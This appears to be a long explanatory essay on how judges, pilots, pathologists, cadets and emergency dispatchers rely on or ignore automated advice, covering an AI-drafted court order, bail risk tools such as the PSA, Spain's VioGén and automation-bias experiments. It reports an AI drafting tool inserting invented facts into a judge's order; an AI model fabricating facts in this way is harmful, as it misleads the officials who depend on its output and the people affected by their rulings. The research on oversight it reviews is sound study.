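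The ruling came fifteen months after Wingate first blocked the law, and it did not revive the law immediately. The plaintiffs had several weeks to request a rehearing, and their lawyer, McKenna Raney, said the law would take effect seven days after that deadline passed or the court denied the request, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026).

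The most obvious errors came to light within two days because the state's lawyers knew the case and had a strong reason to read closely. The former husband in the invented example has neither advantage. He learns of the order when a police officer hands it to him, and he may not have a lawyer at the hearing. If the findings included a threat he never made, the judge who signed them might be the only person who could notice before the order reached him.

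### Whether the AI advised anything

Nothing on the public record shows that Perplexity recommended the restraining order. At the appeal hearing, Smith asked a lawyer for the plaintiffs whether the use of false information from AI was a serious matter. The lawyer agreed that it was, "but it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the order, News From The States reports. Smith wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law, but that reads as sarcasm, and the published passages contain no evidence that the software chose the outcome.

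Parasuraman and colleagues separate four functions that can be automated. The clerk had automated some of the gathering and analysis of information and at least part of the writing, but people apparently still chose the action. By contrast, if the duty judge reads the file and writes the order herself, the software takes over only the choice of action, which still needs her consent.

The line between drafting an order and advising the judge is less firm than the plaintiffs' lawyer suggested. A draft order has to grant or refuse the request, so a judge who has not yet decided may be given a fluent argument for one side. Invented facts can also influence the decision, even if the draft contains no advice. A judge who reads a false claim that three colleges have closed their programs will take the harm more seriously, and may sincerely believe afterwards that he reached his conclusion entirely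 on his own.

Judges relied on other people's drafts long before AI. Law clerks write first versions of opinions, and lawyers often submit proposed orders for a judge to sign. If a draft that comes before the decision is a hidden recommendation, clerks have been making hidden recommendations for generations. The practical difference is that a judge can ask a clerk where a fact came from and expect an honest answer, while a chatbot may answer the same question with another fabrication.

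To find out whether the draft influenced Wingate, we would need to know what the clerk asked Perplexity to write, what it produced and whether the judge had already decided. In his letter, Wingate explains none of this and describes the software only in general terms, as a drafting assistant. If he decided first and asked for a draft that granted the order, the software probably influenced only the reasons, but if the draft came first, it could also have influenced the decision.

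Another federal judge, Xavier Rodriguez of the Western District of Texas, wrote a 130-page set of findings and conclusions in the traditional way and noted how long it took. As an experiment, he then had an AI tool draft findings in the same case, but only after he had released his own, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*. The AI draft could not have affected a decision that was already public. It also couldn't have saved him any work, which is the main reason most courts would want one. Supporters of the technology told Bloomberg Law that it could ease backlogs caused by a shortage of judges and support staff.

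A judge can check a drafting tool's output against the record line by line, for example to confirm that a party joined the lawsuit, but she can't check a recommendation to issue an order this way. Every fact on the duty judge's screen could be accurate and the advice could still be poor, because it also depends on the threshold for recommending an order and on how well the system predicts. To judge the advice, she might need the results of several hundred earlier requests, which nobody can assemble at 2 a.m.

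### China's smart courts

Advice is harder for a judge to refuse when the judge must explain the refusal. In July 2022 the South China Morning Post reported that judges in China had to consult an AI system in every case and, if they rejected its recommendation, give a written explanation for the record. The system was part of the "smart court" program of the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court. Its software looked up earlier cases, suggested which laws applied and drafted documents.

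In December of that year the Supreme People's Court issued opinions on the use of AI in courts. They do not allow AI to decide in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes. Its results are for reference only, the judge remains responsible, and users may choose whether to use a tool and may stop at any time. A judge who is free to switch off the software can hardly be required to explain departing from its advice, so the rule the newspaper described probably no longer applies as a general duty. But the opinions did not expressly repeal it, and a local court could still press its judges to explain rulings that depart from the usual pattern.

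Judges outside China can also have a duty to explain, even when no software is involved. A US federal judge who imposes a sentence outside the range in the federal sentencing guidelines has to state specific reasons in writing. These reasons help an appeals court review the sentence and can discourage judges from acting on a whim. But the guidelines are public, and a defendant's lawyer can argue in open court that the judge calculated the range wrongly, which isn't possible with a recommendation that only the judge sees.

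Requiring judges to explain every refusal also makes it harder to learn whether the advice is any good. Suppose judges under this rule followed the system in 97% of cases. Some may have doubted the advice but followed it because they were tired and a refusal meant more work. The figure therefore wouldn't show that judges trust the advice, though the court might present it that way.

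## Risk scores in bail and protection-order decisions

Researchers can follow thousands of cases and count who missed court or was arrested again, which gives them the track record that a duty judge lacks. They have done this mostly in American bail courts, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release someone before trial, and on what terms.

The software in these courts is usually simpler than its reputation suggests, and anyone can follow its arithmetic by hand. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research, concludes that most risk tools in use rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning.

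### How nine facts become a release condition

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a scoring tool that dozens of US jurisdictions give to judges for that first decision. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid researchers to build it. Arizona Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) lists its nine inputs, which do not include race or gender: the person's age, whether the current offense is violent, any pending charge at the time of the offense, earlier misdemeanor convictions, earlier felony convictions, earlier violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration.

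The tool estimates how likely the person is to miss court, to face a new arrest, and to face a new arrest for a violent offense. Each fact about the person adds points according to how strongly it predicted that outcome in past cases. For example, an invented defendant, aged 30, has a pending charge, one old misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date last year. For missing court, the pending charge adds one point, the conviction one and the missed date two. His four points, out of a possible seven, become a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. For a new arrest, the pending charge counts for more, adding three of his five points, and he again scores 4. For violence, the software shows only a flag or no flag.

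Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) supports courts that use the tool. Its *PSA Requirements* (2022) require staff to calculate the scores with software rather than by hand, keep the three scores separate, and include the person's result on each of the nine factors in every report.

APPR's *How the PSA Works* tells courts to use a locally developed Release Conditions Matrix, which links scores to suggested terms such as release on a promise to return, release with monitoring, or cash bail. A score of 4 carries no recommendation without the matrix, so the same defendant could get a suggestion of release in one county and cash bail in another. The matrix serves the same purpose as the threshold in a flood prompt, and the people who write it make the same kind of policy judgment.

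According to Imai, Jiang and colleagues' *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, received a printout of the scores and the recommendation, along with the age and criminal history on which they were based. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers sometimes added facts about the person's job or family. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a hearing there in which the district attorney's office wanted a $300 cash bond from a man with three pending misdemeanor cases and a missed court date. His lawyer asked for a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return. The presiding official thought it was "a close call" and chose to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment".

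Researchers often measure how well a risk score predicts with a statistic called the AUC. It is the chance that the tool gave a randomly chosen person who later missed court a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't, counting ties as half. A coin flip would get 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an earlier review that found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA. These values are clearly better than chance, but the tools still often rank people wrongly. Very few validation studies report calibration, so a judge may know that a 4 means a higher risk than a 3 without knowing what probability either score stands for.

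### Kentucky judges and their old habits

In 2011 Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, examined more than one million criminal cases for *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Judges changed how they set bail at first. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people who could leave without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, but that more than half of that rise had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson told the outlet that judges were "going back to their prior ways".

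The number of people released rose only a little. This is possible because many defendants who no longer had to post bail would have paid it and been released anyway. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose, and racial disparities did not change. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed the tool in every case.

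The drift back shows that judges stopped agreeing with the tool, but not why they stopped or whether the tool was sound. Some may have noticed that people they released on its advice were missing court, and others may have found the old routine easier.

A later Kentucky study, Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separates the effect of a recommendation from that of the risk score. It uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges changed their decisions even when the predictions stayed the same.

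Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake. If she releases a man and he commits a crime, she can point to the official advice. This explanation fits the results but is hard to prove, since a judge might also treat the recommendation as a sign of what the court's administrators consider normal. Either way, the words "release recommended" influence the decision beyond any information they give about the defendant.

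Kentucky got a much larger change when, instead of relying on persuasion, it began releasing some low-level arrestees on standard terms without waiting for a judge. Albright (2025) estimates that this program, called Administrative Release, raised the rate of release without money bail by 50 percentage points among eligible defendants, more than tripling it.

### What happened when judges saw the score at random

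The Kentucky law applied everywhere at once, so researchers could not compare similar cases with and without the tool. They could make that comparison in Dane County, where court clerks numbered cases in the order they arrived and staff gave the judge the PSA only if the number ended in an even digit. In the first analysis, which covered 1,891 cases, the judge chose a signature bond in 705 of 943 cases without the PSA and 705 of 948 with it, or about 75% in each group.

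The printout did affect some decisions, though. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used a slightly updated version of the data and compared each decision with the PSA's recommendation, including in cases where the judge never saw it. Decisions matched the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw it. Some became harsher and others more lenient, so the overall share barely changed.

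The changes did not affect the judge's misclassification rate, which counts both needless cash bail and signature bonds for people who went on to miss court or commit a crime. Following the PSA in every case would probably have been worse, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have attended court and committed no crime. These results come from interim data from one county.

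A newer trial tested the same tool in four Utah counties. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 9,855 cases from the trial, in which judges logged in to an online system and decided from the file alone, with no hearing and no lawyers. This is closer to the duty judge's situation at 2 a.m. than a courtroom is. The Utah judges were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations, whereas in Dane County the recommendations tended to be harsher than the judge. The Utah judges imposed cash bail where the PSA recommended release in 52.7% of all cases when they did not see the PSA, and in 46.1% when they did.

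| Judge's decision matches the PSA's recommendation | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Judge did not see the PSA | 70% | 42% |
| Judge saw the PSA | 76% | 48% |

Agreement started at very different levels in the two courts, but the PSA raised it by about six points in each. Two trials are too few to establish a rule, but their results fit Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion that such tools have had, at most, modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

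The table also shows why an agency should be careful with its own figures on how often judges follow a risk score. Dane County's judge followed the PSA in three-quarters of cases, but would have reached the same result in most of those cases without it.

### The outcomes nobody sees

To claim that a tool beats a judge, a researcher has to know what would have happened if the people the judge jailed had been released. Nobody knows, because people in jail aren't free to miss court or commit a crime outside. The judge's decision therefore determines which outcomes appear in the data, which is known as the selective-labels problem.

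Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and police rearrest 14 of them, or 20%. A tool would also release 70, but it would jail 20 of the people she released and release 20 of the people she jailed. Police rearrested six of the 50 people both would release. Anywhere from none to all of the other 20 might have been rearrested if released, so the tool's rearrest rate could be anywhere from 9% to 37%. The tool beats the judge only if fewer than eight of those 20 would have been rearrested, and the records don't include that number because she jailed them.

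A researcher might fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score. But the judge may have jailed them for a reason the score leaves out, such as a threat described in the police report. If so, the assumption makes the tool look better than it is.

The raw Utah figures are easy to misread. Among defendants for whom the PSA recommended release but whose judges did not see the recommendation, police rearrested 9.8% of those the judge released and 14.0% of those who got cash bail. The difference alone can't show whether the judges recognized the more dangerous people or whether some defendants lost their jobs during a few weeks in jail, making a later arrest more likely.

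If researchers randomly choose which cases come with a score, the two groups contain similar people, so they can measure whether seeing the score changes the number of mistakes. They still can't say exactly how many mistakes a tool would make on its own, because no court in these trials based its decisions on the PSA alone.

### Judges who overrule the tool

Another solution compares strict and lenient judges. If similar defendants are assigned to them by chance, researchers can use the lenient judges' cases to see what happens to some of the people strict judges would have jailed. They can then extrapolate from these cases to estimate what would happen if everyone below a given risk score went free.

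Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, did this in a large mid-Atlantic city with about 60 bail judges. The city used its own risk tool, not the PSA, and the data run from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges usually made up their minds by reading a report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. The report showed the two risk scores, a recommendation, and information the tool did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges and the person's address.

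Judges overruled the tool in 18% of cases. They rejected about 12% of its recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations to detain. To compare the judges fairly with the tool, the researchers asked how it would have done if it had released the same share of people as each judge. Under this method, a judge who is more lenient than the tool but ranks defendants the same way scores the same as the tool.

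About 90% of judges did worse than the tool. On average, their decisions to overrule it raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, and nearly 70% of judges could have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to overrule. About 10% of judges did better than the tool.

The better judges overruled the tool about as often as the weaker judges, and in broadly similar kinds of cases, but they seem to have made better use of information the tool left out. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

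These figures depend heavily on the method for estimating the missing outcomes. When Angelova and colleagues assumed only the best or the worst about every jailed defendant, without using the random assignment of judges, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. The 90% figure is more informative because it draws on outcomes from lenient judges' cases, but it is valid only if the same pattern holds among defendants whom even those judges rarely released.

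The result appears to contradict the one from Dane County, where the tool alone did worse than the judge. However, the studies examined different tools and courts, and they also made different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's actual recommendations, including the local matrix that set its level of caution. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the tool to match each judge's release rate, so they tested only how well it ranked people. A tool can rank defendants well and still give poor advice if its cutoff is too low. If that happened in Dane County, rewriting the matrix might help more than training the judge to follow the tool's advice.

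### Spain's VioGén

A bail tool is mostly used to help decide whether to keep a suspect in jail. VioGén, which Spain's interior ministry launched in 2007, estimates whether a woman who has reported her partner or former partner will suffer further violence. The police use the estimate first, and the court then receives it.

1. An officer takes the woman's complaint and answers a questionnaire about the latest attack, the man's past behavior and her circumstances. The version in use in 2022 had 35 questions.
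2. The software weighs the answers and produces a risk level. Until 2025 there were five: negligible, low, medium, high and extreme.
3. The officer can keep that level or raise it, but not lower it.
4. The final level determines the minimum protection the police provide, from occasional phone calls to a constant guard. They repeat the assessment as the case develops.
5. The report goes to court with the police file, and a judge who is considering a protection order can take it into account.

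Officers can raise the risk level but rarely do. Officials told The New York Times in 2024 that police accepted the software's result about 95% of the time.

The newspaper opened its investigation with the case of Lobna Hemid, whose husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack in January 2022. An officer filled in the questionnaire, VioGén rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. Her husband went free after a night in custody and killed her seven weeks later. In a 2016 case, VioGén rated the risk to a woman near Seville as negligible. A judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score as one of the reasons, and her husband killed her about a month later.

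According to government figures in the same article, men had killed at least 247 women since 2007 after VioGén assessed them. In a judicial review of 98 of those killings, 55 of the women, more than half, had been rated at negligible or low risk. The ratings still seem to distinguish between cases to some extent. About 83% of active cases had one of those two ratings in 2024, so if the ratings carried no information, roughly 81 of the 98 women should have had one. Relative to the number of cases, killings were several times more frequent at the higher risk levels. The comparison is rough because the killings and the count of active cases come from different periods.

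Selective labels distort these figures too. A woman with a high rating gets more protection, and if nothing happens to her, nobody can tell whether the police prevented an attack or the rating was too high. Women with low ratings get little protection, so their outcomes are better evidence of the risk they faced. According to The Times, 14% of women rated low and 8% of those rated negligible later reported further harm.

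The ministry replaced the system with VioGén 2 in January 2025 and removed the "negligible" level, so every reported case now starts at "low" or above. The change could have helped the woman near Seville, because the judge would not have seen her risk rated "negligible". It would not by itself have changed Hemid's rating, which was already "low". Its effect on killings will be hard to measure, since Spain records around fifty a year and many victims had never gone to the police.

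### Two errors behind one acceptance rate

A bail judge can jail someone who would have come back to court, or release someone who goes on to hurt somebody. A judge deciding on a protection order can likewise restrict someone needlessly or fail to protect someone. Failures to protect are usually discovered, because there is a victim and often a police report, but needless restrictions rarely are, because a person in jail can't prove how they would have behaved outside. Judges who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to restrict people too often.

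An acceptance rate says nothing about either error. Imagine two courts that each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and reject 50.

| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations rejected | 0 of 900 | 50 of 900 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 50 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 95% |
| Under-reliance rate | 0% | 5.6% |
| Over-reliance rate | 50% | 100% |

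Court A's judges catch half of the system's mistakes, while Court B's judges catch none and make 50 of their own. Spain's 95% figure is consistent with either pattern. Even the over-reliance rate doesn't show who is harmed, because a wrong recommendation may have been to restrict someone or to leave someone unprotected. To find out, a court would have to count these two kinds of error separately, which requires outcomes that are missing because of selective labels.

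Judges can also become more likely to follow advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before standing in a competitive election. Their behavior returned to normal shortly after the vote. Missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed, so the judges had jailed more people with little visible benefit.

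Imai and colleagues use the Utah data to make a more basic criticism of risk scores. A score predicts what a person will do if the judge does not intervene, but the judge needs to know how intervening would change that. They divide defendants into four groups: those who would not commit a crime either way, those whom cash bail would stop from committing one, those who would commit one regardless, and those who would commit one only if cash bail were imposed. A high score doesn't show whether a defendant belongs to the second group or the third, but cash bail prevents crime only in the second.

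Their alternative, a "triage score", compares the likely results of each decision and lets a court choose how much weight to give to cash bail, new crimes and needless restriction. When they gave more weight to bail and needless restriction, the gap between judges with and without the PSA grew. The PSA's value may therefore depend on how much a court objects to jailing people unnecessarily.

The duty judge also has to consider whether the former husband would obey a court order. If he would, signing one may be enough to keep the woman safe. If he would ignore it, she may need a police guard or somewhere else to sleep that night. His risk score could be the same in both cases.

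## Why people accept or ignore automated advice under pressure

Court records show whether a judge followed a risk score or overruled it, but they seldom show why. Experimenters can learn more because they decide when the advice will be wrong and watch how people respond. They have tested students, pilots, pathologists and army cadets, as well as dispatchers answering real emergency calls. Their results don't support the view that people under pressure do whatever a computer tells them.

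### Over-reliance and under-reliance

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a person accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of correct recommendations that the person rejects. If an official receives 100 recommendations, each either to evacuate or to stay, and 90 are right, the over-reliance rate is the share of the 10 wrong ones that the official accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of the 90 right ones that the official rejects.

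| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Wrong recommendations | 7 | 3 | 10 |

Her over-reliance rate is 7/10, or 70%, and her under-reliance rate is 5/90, or about 6%. Because there are only two possible actions, she takes the right one whenever she rejects a wrong recommendation. She therefore makes 85 + 3 = 88 right decisions, compared with the 90 the system would have made alone.

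To be as accurate as the system, a person who sometimes overrides it must reject as many wrong recommendations as right ones. That gets harder as the system improves. If 99 of 100 recommendations were right and she rejected one of those 99, she could at best match the system, and only by also rejecting the wrong one. If there were more than two options, rejecting a wrong recommendation would also help less, because she might then choose another wrong option.

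But counting right decisions treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose her five mistaken rejections led to needless evacuations, at the $2 million each used earlier, and the three errors she caught would have left people in the path of a flood. Her mistaken rejections then cost $10 million, and the errors she caught saved $114 million (three losses of $40 million, less the cost of three evacuations). She was worth having because she saved a net $104 million, even though she scored two points below the system. If she had instead rejected five necessary evacuations and prevented three needless ones, her score would have been the same, but she would have caused a net loss of $184 million.

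### The 1999 flight experiment

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Much of the later research starts from this study. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes the method in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a target centered while they watched a map and a set of gauges for events that required them to press a button. Half of them had an automated aid that announced the events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the map and gauges were always accurate.

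The aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly. In six it gave no prompt, and in another six it gave a wrong one. When there was no prompt, students with the aid missed 41% of events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the prompt was wrong, students followed it 65% of the time even though the correct information was on the screen, and nearly a quarter followed all six wrong prompts.

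The researchers designed those 12 events to lead people into mistakes. Over all 100 events, students with the aid did better, with about 89 correct responses against 84 for those without it. The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that people without the aid outperformed those who had it, which fits the events on which the aid failed but not the total in Skitka's report. By a rough calculation from her figures, the aid would have stopped helping students once it failed on about one event in five, assuming they behaved the same way with a worse aid.

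### Why people defer

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) sets out several explanations that Skitka and her colleagues proposed. The simplest is that the aid saves effort, since someone who expects the computer to report every problem has little reason to keep scanning the gauges. This fits the missed events well, but students with the aid found the task as hard as those without it, and thought they were trying as hard. They also did no better with the joystick, so if the aid saved them effort, they didn't notice it or use it elsewhere.

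People may also believe that the system knows more than they do. A pilot who has not followed events closely might assume that he missed something, rather than that the computer is wrong. Students who thought that following the aid made them more accurate made more errors of both kinds. But the students as a group thought, on average, that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, and they still followed most of the wrong ones. Doubting a machine in general apparently doesn't make people check the particular advice it gives.

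People can also miss or discount evidence that contradicts automated advice. They may never look at the relevant gauge, may look at it without taking in what it shows, or may read it and trust the computer more. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which pilots received a false engine-fire message. Experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine, then said on a questionnaire that the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire.

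Pilots' own accounts may not explain why they followed automated advice. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots in simulated flights tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An official who has accepted bad advice could likewise describe, in good faith, supporting evidence that was never on the screen.

Finally, people feel less responsible for a task they share. Psychologists call the resulting drop in effort social loafing, and Skitka's group suggested that it also occurs when the other team member is a computer. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors. In a follow-up with 144 students, some worked with a partner who had to watch the same instruments while doing multiplication problems. These pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as students who worked alone.

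A sense of personal responsibility might help, but it may be hard to instill. Mosier and her colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. But when the experimenters tried to make pilots accountable, performance did not change significantly, so the first finding may only reflect that careful pilots tend to feel accountable.

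Loss of skill may add to these problems over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, lists human oversight among the safeguards for AI but finds limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*, the experts warn that people may over-rely on AI output even when it is wrong. They cite a study in which clinicians' rate of detecting tumors during colonoscopy was 6% lower after several months of working with AI assistance. A before-and-after comparison can't show by itself that the AI caused the decline. But an official who is out of practice at reading river gauges has more reason to accept a prompt and is less able to notice when it is wrong.

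### Pathologists and the pull of a number

The students in 1999 either pressed a button or didn't. When a system shows a number instead, it can shift a person's judgment without replacing it, through anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first figure one sees.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts for anchoring and automation bias. More than half of the experts had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images of tissue, then did so again after a two-week break, this time with an estimate from a working AI system on the screen. The system was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

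Researchers often measure the influence of advice by how far a person moves toward it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees 40% on the screen and settles on 30% has moved halfway toward the advice, which is a weight of 0.5. On a slightly different version of this measure, the experts averaged 0.51. A move of that size could easily change whether an official orders an evacuation. If she first puts the chance of a flood at 3% and the screen shows 9%, moving halfway takes her to 6%. That is above the 5% threshold for evacuating, even though she still thinks the computer's figure is too high.

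A weight of 0.5, which means moving halfway toward the advice, can be reasonable because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is usually sensible. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved only about 30% of the way, which is often too little. The better evidence of bias is that the experts also moved toward the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, though not as far.

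The researchers then counted how often an expert's estimate crossed a cutoff of 25% tumor cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been on the correct side of the cutoff when working alone moved to the wrong side. In another 29, an expert moved from the wrong side to the correct one.

The over-reliance rate, meaning the share of wrong advice that experts accepted, must have been higher than this 7%, because the 560 estimates include those for which the AI was right. On the other hand, no group repeated the task without AI, and experts often disagree about tumor cell percentages, so some of the 38 estimates might have changed after two weeks anyway.

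Experts with more experience, or with more confidence in their unaided estimates, adjusted those estimates less toward the AI's advice. This protects them from the AI's mistakes but also makes them less accurate when its advice is right.

### West Point cadets and the general public

Soldiers train to act quickly on information from machines, which could make them either more deferential than civilians or better at judging when to trust a system. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, tested in 2025, with 702 people from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. Everyone in the comparison group was aged 25 or under and had some university education.

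Each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice that the researchers said came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. Their main analysis covers the easier trials with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

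The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. As in the pathology study, the totals behind these percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, they estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

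The researchers think West Point's training may explain the gap, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77% in the practice rounds against 52% for the public, which is close to guessing. Someone who can identify an aircraft needs advice less, and five practice trials measure that skill only roughly.

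Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI system or a person made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the description of testing was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the cadets were responding to an assurance they could not check. An official who reads "extensively tested" in a vendor's brochure cannot check it either.

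Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice at almost the same rate, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials respectively, which would make ignoring good advice far more common than following bad advice. These figures need caution because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI merely agreed with the cadet's first answer. About 44% of the cadets' 1,180 easier trials, or some 520, should have come with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516. Because the researchers defined following advice as switching to it, a cadet who kept a correct answer that the AI confirmed may count as having rejected correct advice.

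### The Copenhagen dispatcher trial

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favor of one's own judgment, even when there is evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

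People can also stop using a system for good reason. Researchers call neglect of automation "disuse", and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often cause it. People also respond less as alarms accumulate, a related effect called alarm fatigue.

The most realistic test here took place at Copenhagen's emergency medical service, where nurses and paramedics answer the calls. If a dispatcher realizes that a patient's heart has stopped, she can tell the caller how to start CPR before the ambulance arrives. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that analyzed live calls and recalculated the chance of a cardiac arrest every second. When the chance passed a threshold, a random draw determined whether the dispatcher saw a conspicuous alert or nothing. The main analysis covers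 654 confirmed arrests.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognized the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of the differences between calls with and without the model's alerts was statistically significant. The model typically detected a cardiac arrest about 20 seconds before the dispatcher did, but the alerts didn't make dispatchers any faster. Dispatchers saw 318 alerts, all of them correct, and would have recognized 22 more arrests if they had heeded every one, an under-reliance rate of about 7%.

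The trial does not show that the alerts were useless. Dispatchers who saw no alert already recognized more than 90% of these arrests, which left little room for improvement, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of ten percentage points. The results are compatible with anything from a slight harm to a gain of about seven points. The trial also covered only arrests that the model had detected, which may have been easier to recognize. Across all 1,110 arrests in the calls that the model processed, dispatchers recognized 77.5% and the model 85.0%.

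The dispatchers had a reason to be wary, because about 82% of the alerts they saw were false. The imaginary river detector described earlier had almost the same share of false alerts, and the cause is again a low base rate, since fewer than 1% of calls involved a cardiac arrest. Acting on every alert might still have been worthwhile. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that doing so in both groups would have identified 54 more arrests and sent out 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each extra arrest. That would have increased such dispatches by 2.7%, which a service with spare ambulances might accept.

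Dispatchers saw only about five alerts a day across the whole center, which weakens the case for alarm fatigue. If false alarms were the problem, their high share of the alerts probably mattered more than their number. The alerts also came without reasons, so a dispatcher could not tell which of the caller's words had set one off. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* uses the Copenhagen tool as its example of a system that did not explain its predictions. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have given dispatchers more training, but they did not test any of these explanations.

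The trial ran in 2018 and 2019, and a newer model might well produce fewer false alarms. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a 2025 review, reports that dispatchers in many parts of the world now use AI assistance and that as many as a quarter of cardiac arrests go unrecognized in the first call. It cites an earlier analysis of 108,607 Copenhagen calls as evidence that machine learning can help. An analysis of past calls can show how many arrests a model would detect, but not whether a dispatcher with a frightened caller on the line will act on the alert.

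### Whether time pressure increases deference

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automated advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on automation more under time limits and another in which they relied on it less. One possible reason for lower reliance is that advice takes time to read and check, so a hurried person may go with a first impression instead. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) argues that automation bias is most dangerous when people are short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. This is a common view, but Gitau gives no data for it.

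The results of their own experiment were mixed. The pathologists had only 10 seconds for half of the images. They abandoned a correct answer for a wrong AI one in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without the limit. But the average weight they gave to the AI's figure rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the limit, a small but statistically significant increase. When the AI led them to the wrong side of the cutoff, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without it. That difference is large, but it is based on 19 cases in each condition, and the researchers did not test it for statistical significance.

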